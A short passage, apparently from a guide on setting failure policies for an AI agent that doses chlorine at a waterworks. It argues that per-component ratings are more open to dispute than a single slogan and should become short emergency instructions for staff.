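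Setting a single order for the whole agent still requires all of these judgements, but it hides them. A manager who writes "availability first" for the dosing agent has decided, among other things, that it should keep sending commands when its permission check fails. The manager may never have thought about that case, and nobody else can dispute the decision because they can't see it. A colleague who disagrees with "moderate" in the memory row can see that rating and dispute it.

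The slogan is easy to remember in an emergency, when nobody will consult a table of 24 ratings. The waterworks should therefore turn its ratings into short instructions before the agent starts work. One might read: "If the two chlorine meters differ by more than 10%, stop the agent, dose by flow and test a sample by hand."
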